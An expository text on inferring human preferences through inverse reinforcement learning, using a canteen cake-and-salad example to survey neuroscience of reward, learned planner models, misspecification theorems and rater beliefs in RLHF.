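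A click task could also help when the reward is unknown. If a customer uncovers the price of every dish but never the calories, they probably care more about price. But they may already know the calories, or prefer not to be reminded of them.

### Where people look

In a real canteen, where the dishes are uncovered, an eye tracker can record which ones the customer looks at. This would help explain why the customer takes salad when the cake is at the back. If they look at the cake and still take salad, they haven't overlooked it. If they never look at it, they may have overlooked it, or they may be avoiding looking at it because they know they give in to cake.

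Looking at a dish may also change how much it counts. In 2010 Krajbich and colleagues extended the drift-diffusion model so that the drift depends on which item the person is looking at (described in Echenique et al., 2025). In the usual form of the extended model, the item the person isn't looking at counts for only a fraction of its value.

Suppose cake and salad are both worth 2 to a customer, and the unattended dish counts for 30% of its value. While the customer looks at the cake, the drift towards it is 2 − 0.6 = 1.4. While they look at the salad, the drift towards the salad is also 1.4. If their eyes move quickly back and forth but rest on the cake 80% of the time, the average drift is 0.84 towards the cake. Their choices and response times will look much like those of the quick customer in the table, whose drift was 0.83, even though this customer likes the two dishes equally. An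 observer with gaze data could see that the cake's position or appearance may be responsible.

But people may also look longer at what they already want. de Langis and colleagues found that annotators reread an answer in about half of trials, most often the one they went on to choose. Rereading may have improved their opinion of that answer, or they may have been checking a choice they had nearly made. An experimenter could distinguish these explanations by controlling how long each answer stays on the screen. If longer exposure made people choose an answer more often, looking would be part of the cause of the choice. The observer would still have to decide whether to correct for this effect, because a second look at a cake may only strengthen a temptation, while rereading an answer may reveal that it is right.

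## Reading preferences from the architecture of the brain

When the canteen customer chooses between the cake and the salad, their brain values both dishes, and neuroscientists can record some of that activity. They have found circuits that respond to reward, circuits that store habits and circuits that produce pleasure. If everyone's brain has the same parts, a researcher could model the planner from those parts instead of guessing which biases a particular person has. The researcher would also have labels for the parts from decades of experiments, which an observer reading an unlabelled program lacks.

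### Reward and surprise

Dopamine is a chemical messenger that a small group of neurons deep in the brain sends to many other regions. In the 1990s Wolfram Schultz and colleagues recorded from these neurons while monkeys received drops of juice. An unexpected drop set off a burst of firing. Once the monkeys had learned that a signal always came before the juice, the burst came at the signal, and the juice no longer changed the firing. When the signal came but the juice didn't, firing dropped at the moment the juice was due.

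This pattern matches a *reward prediction error*, the gap between what happened and what the animal expected. Many reinforcement-learning programs learn from the same quantity:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s),

where r is the reward just received, V(s) is the total reward the learner expected from the state it was in, and V(s′) is what it expects from the state it has reached. The learner then corrects V(s) by adding αδ, where α sets how fast it learns. Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues (2024), in *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, count the link between these programs and the brain's reward circuits among the most celebrated successes of computational neuroscience.

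To infer a reward from a prediction error, an observer needs to know what the person expected. Suppose eating cake gives our customer a reward of 4, they start with no expectations, and α is 0.5. The first cake produces an error of 4 and raises the expectation to 2. The second produces an error of 2 and the third an error of 1. By the tenth lunch the error is below 0.01, and the error for a salad with a reward of 1, eaten as often, would also be close to zero. An observer who records dopamine from a regular customer therefore learns little about which dish rewards them more, unless the canteen surprises them, for example by running out of the cake they expect, which produces an error of about −4.

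Such surprises would help rule out the indifferent pair, whose reward is zero everywhere, since a person built that way would show no reaction when the cake ran out. They are less useful for distinguishing the tempted customer, who prefers salad but gives in to nearby cake, from the inattentive one, who prefers cake but overlooks it at the back. An observer could hand each of them an unexpected cake and an unexpected salad and compare the bursts. The inattentive customer should show a larger burst for cake, but the tempted customer might too, because something has to make the cake tempting.

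The brain's structure also doesn't rule out the reversed planner-reward pair. We call the burst a reward because animals repeat whatever came before it, but we could also describe the same brain as registering harm and repeating whatever led to it. To reject that description, we have to assume that animals learn to pursue what is good for them by their own standards.

### Habits and maps

The brain can use prediction errors in more than one way. A *model-free* learner stores a value for each action and raises it when the action turns out well, which resembles habit. A *model-based* learner keeps a map of where each action leads and uses it to work out the best route, which resembles deliberate planning.

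In 2011, Nathaniel Daw and colleagues published a test for telling them apart, now known as the two-step task. In each round, a participant chooses between two pictures. Each picture leads to its own second pair of pictures on 70% of rounds and to the other picture's pair on 30%. The participant then picks one from that pair and may win money, and the odds of winning drift slowly over the rounds.

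In a version of the same arrangement with two doors, the left door leads to canteen A 70% of the time and to canteen B 30% of the time, and the right door does the opposite. One day the customer takes the left door, ends up in B and has an excellent lunch. A model-free learner credits the left door and takes it again. A model-based learner who now values lunch in B at 8 and lunch in A at 4 calculates that the left door is worth 0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × 8 = 5.2 and the right door 6.8, and switches to the right door.

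| What happened after the last choice of door | Model-free learner | Model-based learner |
|---|---|---|
| Usual canteen, good lunch | Repeats the choice | Repeats the choice |
| Unusual canteen, good lunch | Repeats the choice | Switches |
| Usual canteen, bad lunch | Switches | Switches |
| Unusual canteen, bad lunch | Switches | Repeats the choice |

Participants behaved like a mixture of the two. Winning made them more likely to repeat a choice, especially when the choice had led where it usually did. In brain scans, signals in the striatum, which receives much of the brain's dopamine, reflected both kinds of valuation.

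The distinction matters to an observer who doesn't know the reward. If the customer takes the left door again the next day, an observer who thinks the customer uses a map will conclude that they prefer canteen A, while one who thinks they act from habit may conclude that they loved their lunch in B. Choices over many days can separate these planner-reward pairs. But the experiment did so with a known reward, since Daw and colleagues assumed that participants wanted the money.

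### Wanting and liking

The neuroscientist Kent Berridge distinguishes *wanting*, the pull that makes an animal go after something, from *liking*, the pleasure it gets. Most people would call both preference. In a series of experiments, he and his colleagues destroyed nearly all the dopamine in rats' brains. The rats stopped seeking food and would have starved without tube feeding. But when the researchers put sugar solution into their mouths, they licked their lips as much as normal rats do.

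*Defining Human Values for Value Learners* (Sotala, 2016) describes a related experiment. Rats normally dislike and avoid an intensely salty taste. After researchers deprived them of salt, the rats began to want it, even though they had not yet tasted it in that state and so could not have learned that they now liked it. An observer who had inferred the rats' rewards from their past reactions would have predicted that they would keep avoiding it.

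Separating wanting from liking shows how a brain could produce the odd row of our first table, in which the customer takes cake on 80% of days but prefers salad. Their brain might produce a strong pull towards cake but more pleasure from salad. Another customer with the same lunches might like cake as much as they want it. Measuring pleasure could distinguish these two people, even though they make the same choices.

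The observer still has to decide whether pleasure, rather than wanting, reveals preferences. Sotala leans towards pleasure, because wanting something without liking it resembles a compulsion, but calls this a preliminary conjecture. It fits a smoker who no longer enjoys cigarettes better than it fits somebody who sits up all night with a sick parent, dislikes every minute and would not choose to be elsewhere. The measurements of pleasure also depend on how researchers interpret behaviour. They read lip-licking as pleasure partly because human babies respond to sugar in the same way.

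### Where the preference might lie

Evolution shaped what people find rewarding, people learn what to value from those rewards, and what they value guides their choices. Researchers looking for preferences in the brain have focused on different points in this chain.

Sotala first rejects reading preferences directly from choices. In one test of self-control, a child points at one of two trays of treats and receives the other. Three-year-olds often point at the tray with five treats and so get the tray with two, even though they understand the rule. If we read their preferences from their pointing, we would conclude that they want fewer treats.

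Sotala proposes instead that human values are concepts. The brain groups together situations in which a person has received rewards, and the resulting concept carries a good or bad feeling that at least partly encodes its value. Feelings spread between concepts much as value spreads between states in a reinforcement-learning program. For example, someone who fears snakes may turn down a trip to the zoo, and later become anxious whenever a friend might suggest one. Sotala also cites a study in which high-school students' feelings about images of health-related behaviour predicted how much they engaged in it, though the habits may have partly caused the feelings. He acknowledges that his account isn't yet specific enough to make new predictions.

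Sarma and Hay (2016), in *Mammalian Value Systems*, divide human values into the drives that people share with other mammals (such as attachment, anger and playfulness), the effects of human intelligence, and several thousand years of culture. A machine that learns from behaviour has to start with some assumption about what people value. They suggest starting with the mammalian drives, so that the machine needs fewer examples and makes fewer harmful mistakes. For planner-reward pairs, this is a prior over rewards. It would give very low probability to a reward that made people wish to be stabbed, but it would help less when two mammalian drives conflict. In one of their examples, a household robot has information that the family pet is nutritious but not that the family loves it. Both drives here are mammalian, since a mammal can have an appetite for meat and also be attached to an animal.

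In Mineault and colleagues' summary, Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, divides the brain into two subsystems. The *learning subsystem*, which includes the neocortex and by his rough estimate makes up 96% of the brain, learns a model of the world from scratch during a person's lifetime. The *steering subsystem*, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains fairly simple circuits that the genome specifies, and sends the learning subsystem rewards and other training signals. Byrnes thinks an adult's learned concepts are too complicated to understand directly, so researchers should study the steering subsystem and the learning rules instead.

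The steering subsystem rewards outward events, such as the taste of sugar, but Byrnes argues in *Reward Function Design* that the innate drives behind friendship, morality and self-image also respond to a person's thoughts. This makes IRL harder, because two people could then do the same thing in the same situation and receive different rewards for it. An observer would have to add thoughts to the states of the MDP before a function R(s, a) could describe either person's rewards.

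In *AI Alignment and Human Reward*, the philosopher Patrick Butlin (2021) asks whether a person's reward function would be worth finding. He defines it as their innate disposition to treat things as good or bad for the purpose of learning. It covers food, some kinds of social contact and injury, but not ice cream, sports or particular friendships, which people have to learn to value. His test is whether a life that scored highly on this function would be good for the person living it. Such a life would plausibly include good relationships, plenty of food and little physical suffering. It might lack knowledge and achievement, but it would include them if progress in learning is itself rewarding, as some psychologists and computer scientists hold.

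In slides from 2026, de Font Reaulx describes a goal-based view, on which reward is the satisfaction of whatever people have come to want for its own sake, such as proving a theorem or seeing their children flourish. One objection given in the slides is that people presumably acquire such goals by learning, but learning itself needs something to aim at, which the goals were supposed to provide.

Suppose our customer has lunch every Thursday with an old friend. Each proposal implies something different about what makes the lunch matter.

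| Proposal | What counts | The Thursday lunch |
|---|---|---|
| Sotala | Concepts that carry good or bad feeling | The friendship matters in itself, because the thought of it feels good |
| Sarma and Hay | Mammalian drives, as a starting guess | Attachment is the guess, and observation must supply this friend |
| Byrnes | Learned likings that innate drives have trained | Social drives explain how the customer came to like this friend |
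| The reward function that Butlin assesses | Innate rewards | Company matters, but this friend does not |
| Goal-based view | Things wanted for their own sake | The friendship matters if keeping it is one of the customer's goals |

A helper that used the innate reward function might replace the friend with somebody more entertaining. This might still meet Butlin's requirement of a good life, but the customer would have good reason to object.

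### Measuring the brain's reward function

*NeuroAI for AI Safety*, a roadmap for using neuroscience to make AI systems safer, includes a plan to infer the brain's reward functions and *loss functions*, the quantities that learning tends to reduce. Mineault and colleagues hope designers could then build the useful ones into machines and leave out others, such as those behind aggression.

One way to look for the brain's objectives is to train artificial networks on various tasks and see which network's internal activity best predicts brain recordings. If a network trained to recognise objects matches the visual cortex, perhaps the cortex has a similar objective. This method has revealed a good deal about how the brain represents things, but it is a poor way to identify objectives. Mineault and colleagues cite a study in which people who spoke only English listened to podcasts. A network trained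 to predict the next word and one trained to translate German into English predicted their brain activity equally well. Scores on a public ranking of vision models have also barely risen in six years. Very different objectives can evidently produce similar internal activity, much as different planner-reward pairs can produce the same policy.

The roadmap suggests inferring rewards by tracing the wiring that feeds the dopamine neurons, working backwards from prediction errors, and combining IRL with brain recordings. Mineault and colleagues warn that the brain's reward function is more complicated than the one in a textbook MDP. It has separate components for food, water, sleep, affection and so on. It depends on the state of the body, so water stops being rewarding once thirst is gone, and it changes over a lifetime. Most laboratory studies of people isolate a single mechanism with a gambling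 task, which shows little about what rewards them in ordinary life.

Birdsong is the best-understood example of a learned reward in animals. A young songbird memorises its tutor's song and then practises. Its dopamine neurons fire in bursts when it sings better than expected and go quiet when it sings worse. The drive to match a tutor may be innate, but the song the bird tries to match depends on which tutor it heard, so a researcher could not identify that song from the bird's genome alone.

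Researchers have since compared inferred rewards with dopamine directly. *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) presents a method that infers a distribution of possible rewards for each state and action instead of a single number. When the method was applied to recordings of mouse behaviour, its estimates correlated with dopamine levels measured in the same animals, and allowing the distribution to be skewed improved the match. Markowitz and colleagues had earlier worked in the other direction. They gave a simulated agent the recorded dopamine as its reward, and the agent reproduced how the mice moved from one action to the next.

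These results are encouraging, but they don't show that dopamine is the mouse's reward. The formula for δ adds γ times the next state's value to the reward, then subtracts the current state's value. Under the standard models of choice, adding a term of this form to a reward leaves behaviour unchanged in the same environment. Cao and colleagues found the same freedom, one number per state, when they counted what a policy leaves unknown. So once the mouse's expectations have settled, an agent rewarded by the mouse's average prediction errors would act just like an agent with the mouse's actual rewards. The two might behave differently if the environment changed.

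### How one brain reads another

People constantly infer each other's preferences, so their brains may contain a working version of the assumptions a machine would need to do the same. Collette, Pauli and colleagues (2017), in *Neural computations underlying inverse reinforcement learning in the human brain*, scanned 43 people while they learned from somebody else's choices. Each participant first ranked ten foods, then watched two other players choose between two foods at a time. One player had tastes like the participant's own, and the other had nearly opposite tastes. Participants correctly worked out both players' rankings.

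In the main task, each player chose repeatedly between slot machines that paid out three of these foods with different, hidden probabilities. Participants saw the choices but never the food. On a third of the rounds, participants chose a machine themselves, knowing they might have to eat what it gave them. To do this, they had to work out from the players' choices what the machines contained, and then apply their own tastes. The players were computer programs that learned about the machines and chose by the noisy-rationality formula, though participants believed they were watching real people on video.

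Participants found their own best machine about as often with the dissimilar player as with the similar one. Collette and colleagues compared several explanations, including an inverse-reinforcement-learning model in which each choice makes the observer more confident that the chosen machine yields the player's favourite food and the rejected one doesn't. This model explained participants' choices better than imitation did, even when the imitator could reverse the choices of a player with opposite tastes. The advantage came mostly from the middle-ranked machine. The researchers explain that the model's adjustable parameters can also fit differences in how much participants liked the middle food, so some of the advantage may reflect that flexibility.

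The scans are harder to explain by imitation. Activity in the dorsomedial prefrontal cortex, a region near the midline at the front of the brain, rose and fell with how much the *player* would value the chosen machine, whether or not the participant shared those tastes. While participants watched the player choose, no region's activity tracked how much they themselves would value the machine. The prefrontal signal was stronger in participants who learned more successfully from the dissimilar player.

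This bears on the problem that an observer could mistake Alice's model of Bob's hopes for her own wishes. An observer who took the signal in a participant's prefrontal cortex for the participant's own preference would conclude, in half of the experiment, that the participant wanted the food they liked least. When participants chose for themselves after watching the dissimilar player, activity in a separate area further forward followed their own valuations. So the brain appears to keep a person's own preferences at least partly separate from their model of someone else's, and an observer might learn to distinguish them too. Collette and colleagues could do so because they already had each participant's ranking of the foods.

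The experiment doesn't show how people would find the right planner for somebody with unknown biases. The players were noisily rational, and participants had already learned the players' tastes by taking their choices between foods at face value. In every model the researchers compared, the observer assumes that players tend to choose what they like. The results fit the view that people start from this assumption, but participants had no reason to question it.

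### Does anyone want their reward signal?

Even a complete map of the reward system would show only what trains a person, which may not be what the person wants. *Reward is not the optimization target*, an essay about artificial agents, offers a way to test whether an agent wants reward itself. The agent is a reward optimiser if it reliably prefers getting the reward signal without eating pizza to eating pizza without getting the signal. An agent that has learned to like pizza through reward may well choose to eat the pizza, even without the signal.

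Byrnes gives a similar example: he is confident that cocaine would give him very intense feelings, but the thought of taking it hardly appeals to him. In his account, people judge a plan by how their brain currently values the thought of it, and taking a drug changes that value much more than reading about it does. A helper that treated his reward function as his preferences would conclude that he would be better off taking cocaine.

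Butlin finds the same difficulty in the theory. Brains generate their reward signals internally, so the learner that receives them is more like a small creature inside the person's head than like the person. If reward were what mattered, direct brain stimulation could provide an excellent life, which many philosophers would deny. Sotala's suggested safeguard is to judge the helper's own actions by the person's present values. If rewiring somebody's brain to make them easier to please is wrong by those values, the helper must not do it.

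That safeguard relies on present values, which can also mislead. Byrnes describes taking out his phone to check Twitter so often that he began reaching for it without knowing why, because his brain had attached value to the movement itself. He sees no sign that the brain's algorithms mark some preferences as ends and others as means. An observer who read off his current values would find that he valued reaching into his pocket, and would need his history or an experiment to discover that this was left over from wanting to check Twitter. Sotala's account suggests an experiment in which the observer removes the original source of reward and sees whether the appeal fades. However, both a fondness for an old friend and a bad habit might survive that test.

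Preferences are hardest to infer when the brain's systems disagree. Butlin notes that people probably use several systems for learning values, and that if these have different reward functions, no single one is the person's reward function. The two-step task doesn't show that the functions differ, because habit and planning can both learn from the same monetary reward. A conflict between wanting and liking is more serious, because an observer who infers preferences from wanting will sometimes choose a different lunch for someone than an observer who infers them from liking.

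Byrnes expects people to resolve some of these conflicts themselves. Someone who notices that two of their preferences conflict can often find a way to satisfy both better, and gets into the habit of looking for one. But Byrnes sets aside the question of how to define human values, and his own plan to copy selected human drives into AI systems after editing them requires someone to choose the edits. Armstrong would keep the conflicting judgements and have someone assign a weight to each.

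Sotala would have the helper predict how the person would resolve the conflict after thinking it over. People often consider a dilemma from different angles until one side feels right, and a machine could simulate this while weighing more considerations than anyone can hold in mind. He accepts that the outcome may depend on which dilemma the person considers first, since an intuition that loses in one dilemma can carry less weight in the next. The method also works poorly for a drug addict who wishes to be free of the craving. Sotala can represent that wish as a bad feeling about being an addict, but he concedes that his account doesn't fully explain why people act against such wishes. The craving and the bad feeling then both count among the person's values, and the helper still needs a reason to serve one over the other.

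## Learning the planner from data, and the cost of getting it wrong

A machine-learning researcher might collect a lot of data on human behaviour and train an algorithm to model how people get from preferences to actions, instead of building a planner from psychology or neuroscience. In *The easy goal inference problem is still hard* (2015), the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano argues that this would fail even with unlimited data and computing power.

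In Christiano's "easy" problem, the observer has a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations, and must find any reasonable approximation to what the person wants. A perfectly accurate model of a person only lets a machine copy that person. To do better, the machine has to know which parts of the behaviour to keep and which to discard as mistakes. Christiano therefore calls the model of error "the main affair". We can't judge that model by its accuracy, as researchers normally would, because a model can predict a decision accurately without separating the good part from the bad part.

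One current predictor is Centaur, a language model fine-tuned in 2025 on people's choices in psychology experiments. It gives a probability for each option a participant might choose. Even if it correctly gave our canteen customer an 80% chance of taking cake, a helper would still not know which dish to order for them.

Christiano accepts that a simple model of human error can work in a narrow task such as driving from one place to another. He doubts it would work for designing a city or running a company, and thinks describing human imperfections may be as hard as describing human behaviour completely. One reader suggested that a machine could protect people's ability to choose for themselves whenever their preferences were unclear. That would avoid some bad mistakes, but the machine would still need to recognise when it was unsure, and a wrong model of error can leave it confident when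 it should be unsure.

### A planner learned from examples

In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tried to learn the planner with as few assumptions as possible. They give the example of a graduate student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks and misses the deadline. The student probably underestimated the work. An observer who instead blamed steep discounting might conclude that the student enjoys writing late at night, and a helper might then delete the draft so the student could enjoy writing it again.

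Their planner is a *value iteration network*, a neural network whose layers approximate repeated Bellman updates. It takes a map and a reward for each square, and returns a probability for each move. Because the network is differentiable, the researchers can calculate how small changes to its weights or to the rewards would change the predicted moves. They can therefore fit either the planner or the rewards while holding the other fixed, or fit both together.

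The tests used random 14 × 14 grids with walls and seven squares that carried rewards or penalties. The six types of simulated demonstrator were an optimal planner, a naive hyperbolic discounter, a sophisticated hyperbolic discounter, a short-sighted planner, and two planners that misjudged where a move would take them, one overconfident and one underconfident. Each type had an error-free and a noisy version, for a total of twelve demonstrators.

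In the first variant, the researchers gave the network the true rewards for 7,000 grids, from which it learned the demonstrator's planner. They then used that planner to infer the rewards in 1,000 other grids. In the second variant, they gave the network none of the demonstrator's rewards. They trained it to imitate a simulated optimal agent, used it to make an initial estimate of the demonstrator's rewards, and then adjusted the planner and rewards together.

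They scored each inferred reward by having an optimal planner pursue it and measuring what share of the maximum true reward the planner collected. The table shows their results averaged over the six error-free and the six noisy demonstrators.

| Planner used to infer the reward | Error-free demonstrators | Noisy demonstrators | All twelve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network that assumes optimality | 87% | 47% | 67% |
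| Network that assumes noisy rationality | 75% | 85% | 80% |
| Network trained on known rewards | 87% | 92% | 90% |
| Network started near optimality, then adjusted | 87% | 86% | 86% |
| Network adjusted without that start | 3% | 3% | 3% |
| Exact near-optimal planner, no network | 96% | 48% | 72% |

On average, both variants did better than a network with a fixed assumption. But when the demonstrators made no random errors, an exact planner that ignored their biases beat every network. Shah and colleagues concluded that using an approximate planner reduced performance far more than learning the biases improved it. That is true for these demonstrators. With noisy ones, however, the exact planner did badly and the learned planners did well, although assuming noisy rationality achieved much of the same improvement.

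The researchers also tested how well each planner-reward pair predicted the demonstrator's moves after they rearranged the walls. For the optimal demonstrator, the network without the near-optimal start predicted best, with 72% of moves correct, but its inferred reward was worth only 3% of the maximum. The exact planner predicted 26% of moves correctly, and its inferred reward was worth 98%. High accuracy is hard for any method because several moves are often equally good. Even so, choosing between these pairs by accuracy would have meant picking a nearly worthless reward, as we would expect from Christiano's argument.

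### Would the learned planner carry over?

Both variants assume the demonstrator plans the same way in similar environments. This assumption doesn't exclude the reversed pair, because a reversed planner can be just as consistent. In the first variant, the known rewards exclude it, because the training data show the demonstrator heading for squares that the researchers have labelled as good.

The second variant assumes that the demonstrator is close to optimal, but uses this assumption only to choose the initial planner, which seeks high rewards. The reversed pair would fit the moves equally well, and the later training doesn't penalise it. But training adjusts the initial planner in small steps, so it tends to settle on a pair whose planner also seeks high rewards.

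In the experiment, the same random generator produced the grids with known rewards and those with unknown rewards. With real people, an observer would have to learn the planner from tasks where the goal is fairly clear, such as chess, and apply it where the goal is unknown, such as choosing lunch. Shah and colleagues call the assumption that the planner stays constant strong, since people probably have different biases in different tasks. Our customer may think several moves ahead at chess but ignore the later effects of what they buy for lunch. An observer using a planner learned from their chess would then mistake the cake for a considered choice.

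The observer also can't use chess to rule out a planner that reverses only food rewards, because that planner plays chess normally. A known-reward task more like choosing lunch could help, such as paying the customer to find the dish with the fewest calories. If the customer missed dishes at the back of the room, that would be evidence that they are inattentive when choosing food. But the payment might suppress the temptation they feel on ordinary days, so the task would be better at revealing what they overlook than what they give in to.

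### Errors that do no harm

Every model of a person will be wrong somewhere, so it helps to know which errors matter. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) set two standards for an observer with unlimited data. The weaker one requires the inferred reward to have the same best policies as the true reward, and the stronger one requires it to rank all policies in the same order.

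Suppose an observer assumes noisy rationality. Skalse and Abate prove that, for planners that give every action some probability, the inferred reward meets the weaker standard if and only if the real planner makes the best actions the most likely in every state. The inferred reward meets the stronger standard only if the person really is noisily rational, though the observer can still be wrong about β.

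Consider a customer who values cake at 10, salad at 9 and soup at 0, and who takes the best dish 80% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. An observer who assumes noisy rationality with β = 1 correctly infers that cake is best, and estimates that it is worth ln 8, or about 2.08, more than each of the other dishes. But the observer also infers that salad and soup are equally good. On a day without cake, a helper using these estimates would have no reason to prefer salad, and if it chose at random, the customer would get soup half the time.

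The reward inferred for the tempted customer fails even the weaker standard, because their most likely action when cake is by the till isn't their best one. The assumption of noisy rationality is therefore robust to errors about how random a person is, and to some errors about the form of the randomness, but not to a bias strong enough to change what they usually do. The assumption of perfect optimality isn't robust to any error.

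Skalse and Abate also prove that nearly every natural model fails if the observer is wrong about the discount rate or how the environment works. For instance, a customer can have a biscuit now, worth 10, or cake one step later, worth 9. With γ = 0.9, the customer discounts the cake to 8.1. An observer who knows the biscuit's value but assumes γ = 0.5 must value the cake at 16.2 to explain the same choices. A helper that used the observer's values without discounting would then wait for the cake, although the biscuit is worth more.

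Researchers often choose γ rather arbitrarily, so this result is worrying. But these theorems only establish whether two rewards are equivalent, not how far apart they are. Skalse and Abate expect a small error in γ to do little harm. The crucial question in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) is whether a slightly wrong model leads to a proportionally small error in the reward.

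### When a small error stays small

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, show that the effect of a wrong planner model on the inferred reward depends on the planner. They measure the difference between the real and assumed planners by *KL divergence*, which is zero when the two give every choice the same probability and grows as the assumed planner gives lower probability to the choices the real planner makes.

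Their negative result covers continuous actions. For any assumed planner and any finite record of behaviour, there is a real planner, as close as we like to the assumed one, for which the squared error in the inferred reward is more than half the largest squared distance between any two candidate rewards.

Suppose the canteen sells salad by weight, up to 500 grams. The observer assumes that people with small appetites take less than 250 grams at 90% of lunches, that people with big appetites take more than 250 grams at 90% of lunches, and that all amounts within each half of the range are equally likely. A customer takes 212.4 grams, which favours a small appetite by 9 to 1.

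Now suppose that at one lunch in a thousand, people with big appetites take 212.4 grams to within half a milligram. This makes that amount nearly 280 times as likely for them, per milligram, as for people with small appetites, so the observer should have reached the opposite conclusion. Yet the KL divergence between the real and assumed planners is never more than about 0.007. If the habit were rarer and more exact, the divergence could be as close to zero as we like.

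A few more lunches would probably correct this mistake, since the customer would usually take more than 250 grams. The real planner could mislead an observer with a longer record only if it had an odd habit at every recorded amount. Hong and colleagues consider such a planner unlikely in practice, because someone would have to construct it around the data.

Their positive result requires the logarithm of each choice's probability to be strongly concave in the numbers θ that describe the reward. This means that its graph curves downwards everywhere by at least a fixed amount c, so it has only one peak. Roughly, as a reward keeps changing in one direction, a choice that has begun to lose its appeal can't regain it. The odd habit breaks this condition, and so do some ordinary navigation problems. When the condition holds,

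average of ‖θ̃ − θ\*‖² ≤ (2/c) × KL divergence,

where θ\* is the true reward and θ̃ is the inferred one. With plenty of data, the reasoning is short. The inferred reward fits the behaviour best under the assumed planner, and the true reward can't fit worse by more than the KL divergence. But because the graph curves downwards, any reward far from the peak fits much worse. The true reward must therefore be close to the peak.

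Hong and colleagues tested this with simulated biases and with ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The players often misjudged gravity and crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained a network to imitate them, then moved the assumed planner in steps from near-optimal play towards the imitation. The error in the inferred position of the pad shrank with these steps. This is encouraging, though the unknown reward was a single number, and a more complicated reward could more easily mask an error in the planner.

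The guaranteed bounds can also be too loose to be useful. One applies to the KL divergence caused by a wrong discount rate. With two actions, rewards no larger than 1, a true γ of 0.9 and an assumed γ of 0.95, the bound is 40. Completely reversing the assumed planner for our canteen customer produces a divergence of only 0.83.

That reversed case shows a more serious limit, because the theorem says a more accurate planner helps, but the observer can't tell from its predictions whether its planner has improved. If the customer has β = −1 and prefers salad, an observer who assumes β = 1 already predicts the lunches perfectly. But the theorem compares the planners at the *true* reward, where the observer's planner would predict cake on only 20% of days, which gives the divergence of 0.83. Hong and colleagues also assume that the right planner would identify the reward uniquely, and set aside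 cases where it wouldn't as a separate problem.

### What raters believe about the machine

An observer may also improve its model of the planner by learning what people are thinking when they give feedback. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people compare two examples of behaviour, an algorithm fits a reward to their answers, and an agent trains on that reward. In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) propose that raters judge a behaviour partly by how capable they think the agent is.

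For example, a car can take a short road along a cliff or a longer road away from it. The short road is better for a flawless driver and worse for a clumsy one. In this model, the rater judges each action by how well things would go if the agent then acted as the rater expects, rather than optimally. Two raters with the same reward can therefore prefer different roads if one expects a flawless driver and the other expects a clumsy one.

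Dandekar and colleagues tested this with a driving simulator. One group watched the car drive safely, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third watched no video. All three groups then compared 15 pairs of clips. Both clips in a pair showed legal driving, but one was faster and the other more cautious. The researchers removed participants who failed attention checks and balanced the groups, which left 46 people in each. They analysed only answers given with extremely high confidence.

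People who had seen the crashes favoured caution more than people who had seen safe driving (p = 0.015). In random pairs with one person from each group, the person who had seen the crashes would be the more cautious rater more often than the reverse, by 31 percentage points. Neither group differed reliably from people who had seen no video. An algorithm that ignored beliefs might conclude that the first group cared more about safety, when the videos had changed only what people expected of the car.

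To find out which rater beliefs about an agent are best for training it, the researchers simulated raters in a grid with a goal and two cliffs. They varied how often the agent moved at random and how often the raters thought it did. An agent that never moved at random earned an average of 7.9 when the raters knew this, and 3.5 when they thought it moved at random half the time. An agent that did move at random half the time averaged −7.4 when the raters knew this, and −8.5 when they thought it never did. Correct beliefs weren't always best, since an agent that moved at random 10% of the time did better when the raters thought it never did.

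Dandekar and colleagues suggest telling raters about the agent's limitations, or regularly showing them its latest behaviour. Ideally, raters need to know how well the agent will perform after training, but nobody knows this when the raters give their answers.

### Teaching people to fit the model

Researchers can also keep the assumed planner and change how people answer. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried this with a game in which a vehicle loses a point for each move, gains one for each coin and 50 for reaching its goal.

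Algorithms commonly assume that people prefer whichever clip has the higher total reward, or *partial return*. Under the alternative *regret* model, people prefer the clip with the better decisions. Suppose the vehicle makes three moves towards the goal in one clip, for −3 points, and three moves away in another while collecting two coins, for −1. People would prefer the second clip under the partial return model, but the first under the regret model if the way back loses more points than the coins add.

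Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues taught every participant the rewards and then tried three ways of influencing their answers. They displayed each clip's partial return or regret, trained people to calculate one of these, or changed the wording of the question.

| Method | People per group | Shift towards partial return | Shift towards regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displaying the quantity | 39 to 43 | Clear | Clear |
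| Training, same game | 10 | Clear | Clear |
| Training, then a different game | 10 | Clear | None |
| Changing the question | 9 | Small | Too small to be reliable |

To encourage partial return, they replaced "Which path do you prefer?" with "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" To encourage regret, they asked, "Which path reflects better decision-making?" In a version of the game with chance events, one question was meant to encourage a third model but reliably shifted answers towards regret.

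In most comparisons, rewards learned from the influenced answers led to near-optimal play more often. Training people to use partial return in the original game was an exception, since it changed their answers as intended but produced worse rewards. The displays wouldn't be available in practice, because calculating them requires the reward the algorithm is trying to learn.

One objection is that these methods change what the researcher is measuring. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say they aim to change how people express a reward, not the reward itself. Their experiment gave participants the rewards, so it can't test whether this would hold for people's own preferences. Someone who has been told that a coin is worth one point has little reason to change their mind about it, but someone who is unsure what they want from lunch may work it out while answering, and the wording of the question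 may affect what they decide.

Leaving people untrained wouldn't solve this problem, since every question has to be worded somehow. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues compare human feedback to a survey, in which answers reflect both people's preferences and how the question was asked. When "Which do you prefer?" comes without an explanation, each person interprets it in their own way, and the algorithm has to infer that interpretation. Training everyone to answer the same well-defined question reduces that uncertainty, which is a clear improvement for a game with stated rewards.

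The researcher must still choose which question to ask the canteen customer, who may say cake when asked which lunch has better immediate outcomes but salad when asked which reflects better decision-making. A helper trained on the first set of answers would order cake, and one trained on the second would order salad. Each set could fit its own model perfectly, so the fit can't justify choosing one question over the other. To justify that choice, the researcher would have to decide whether the customer's immediate enjoyment or their judgement of a good decision should count.
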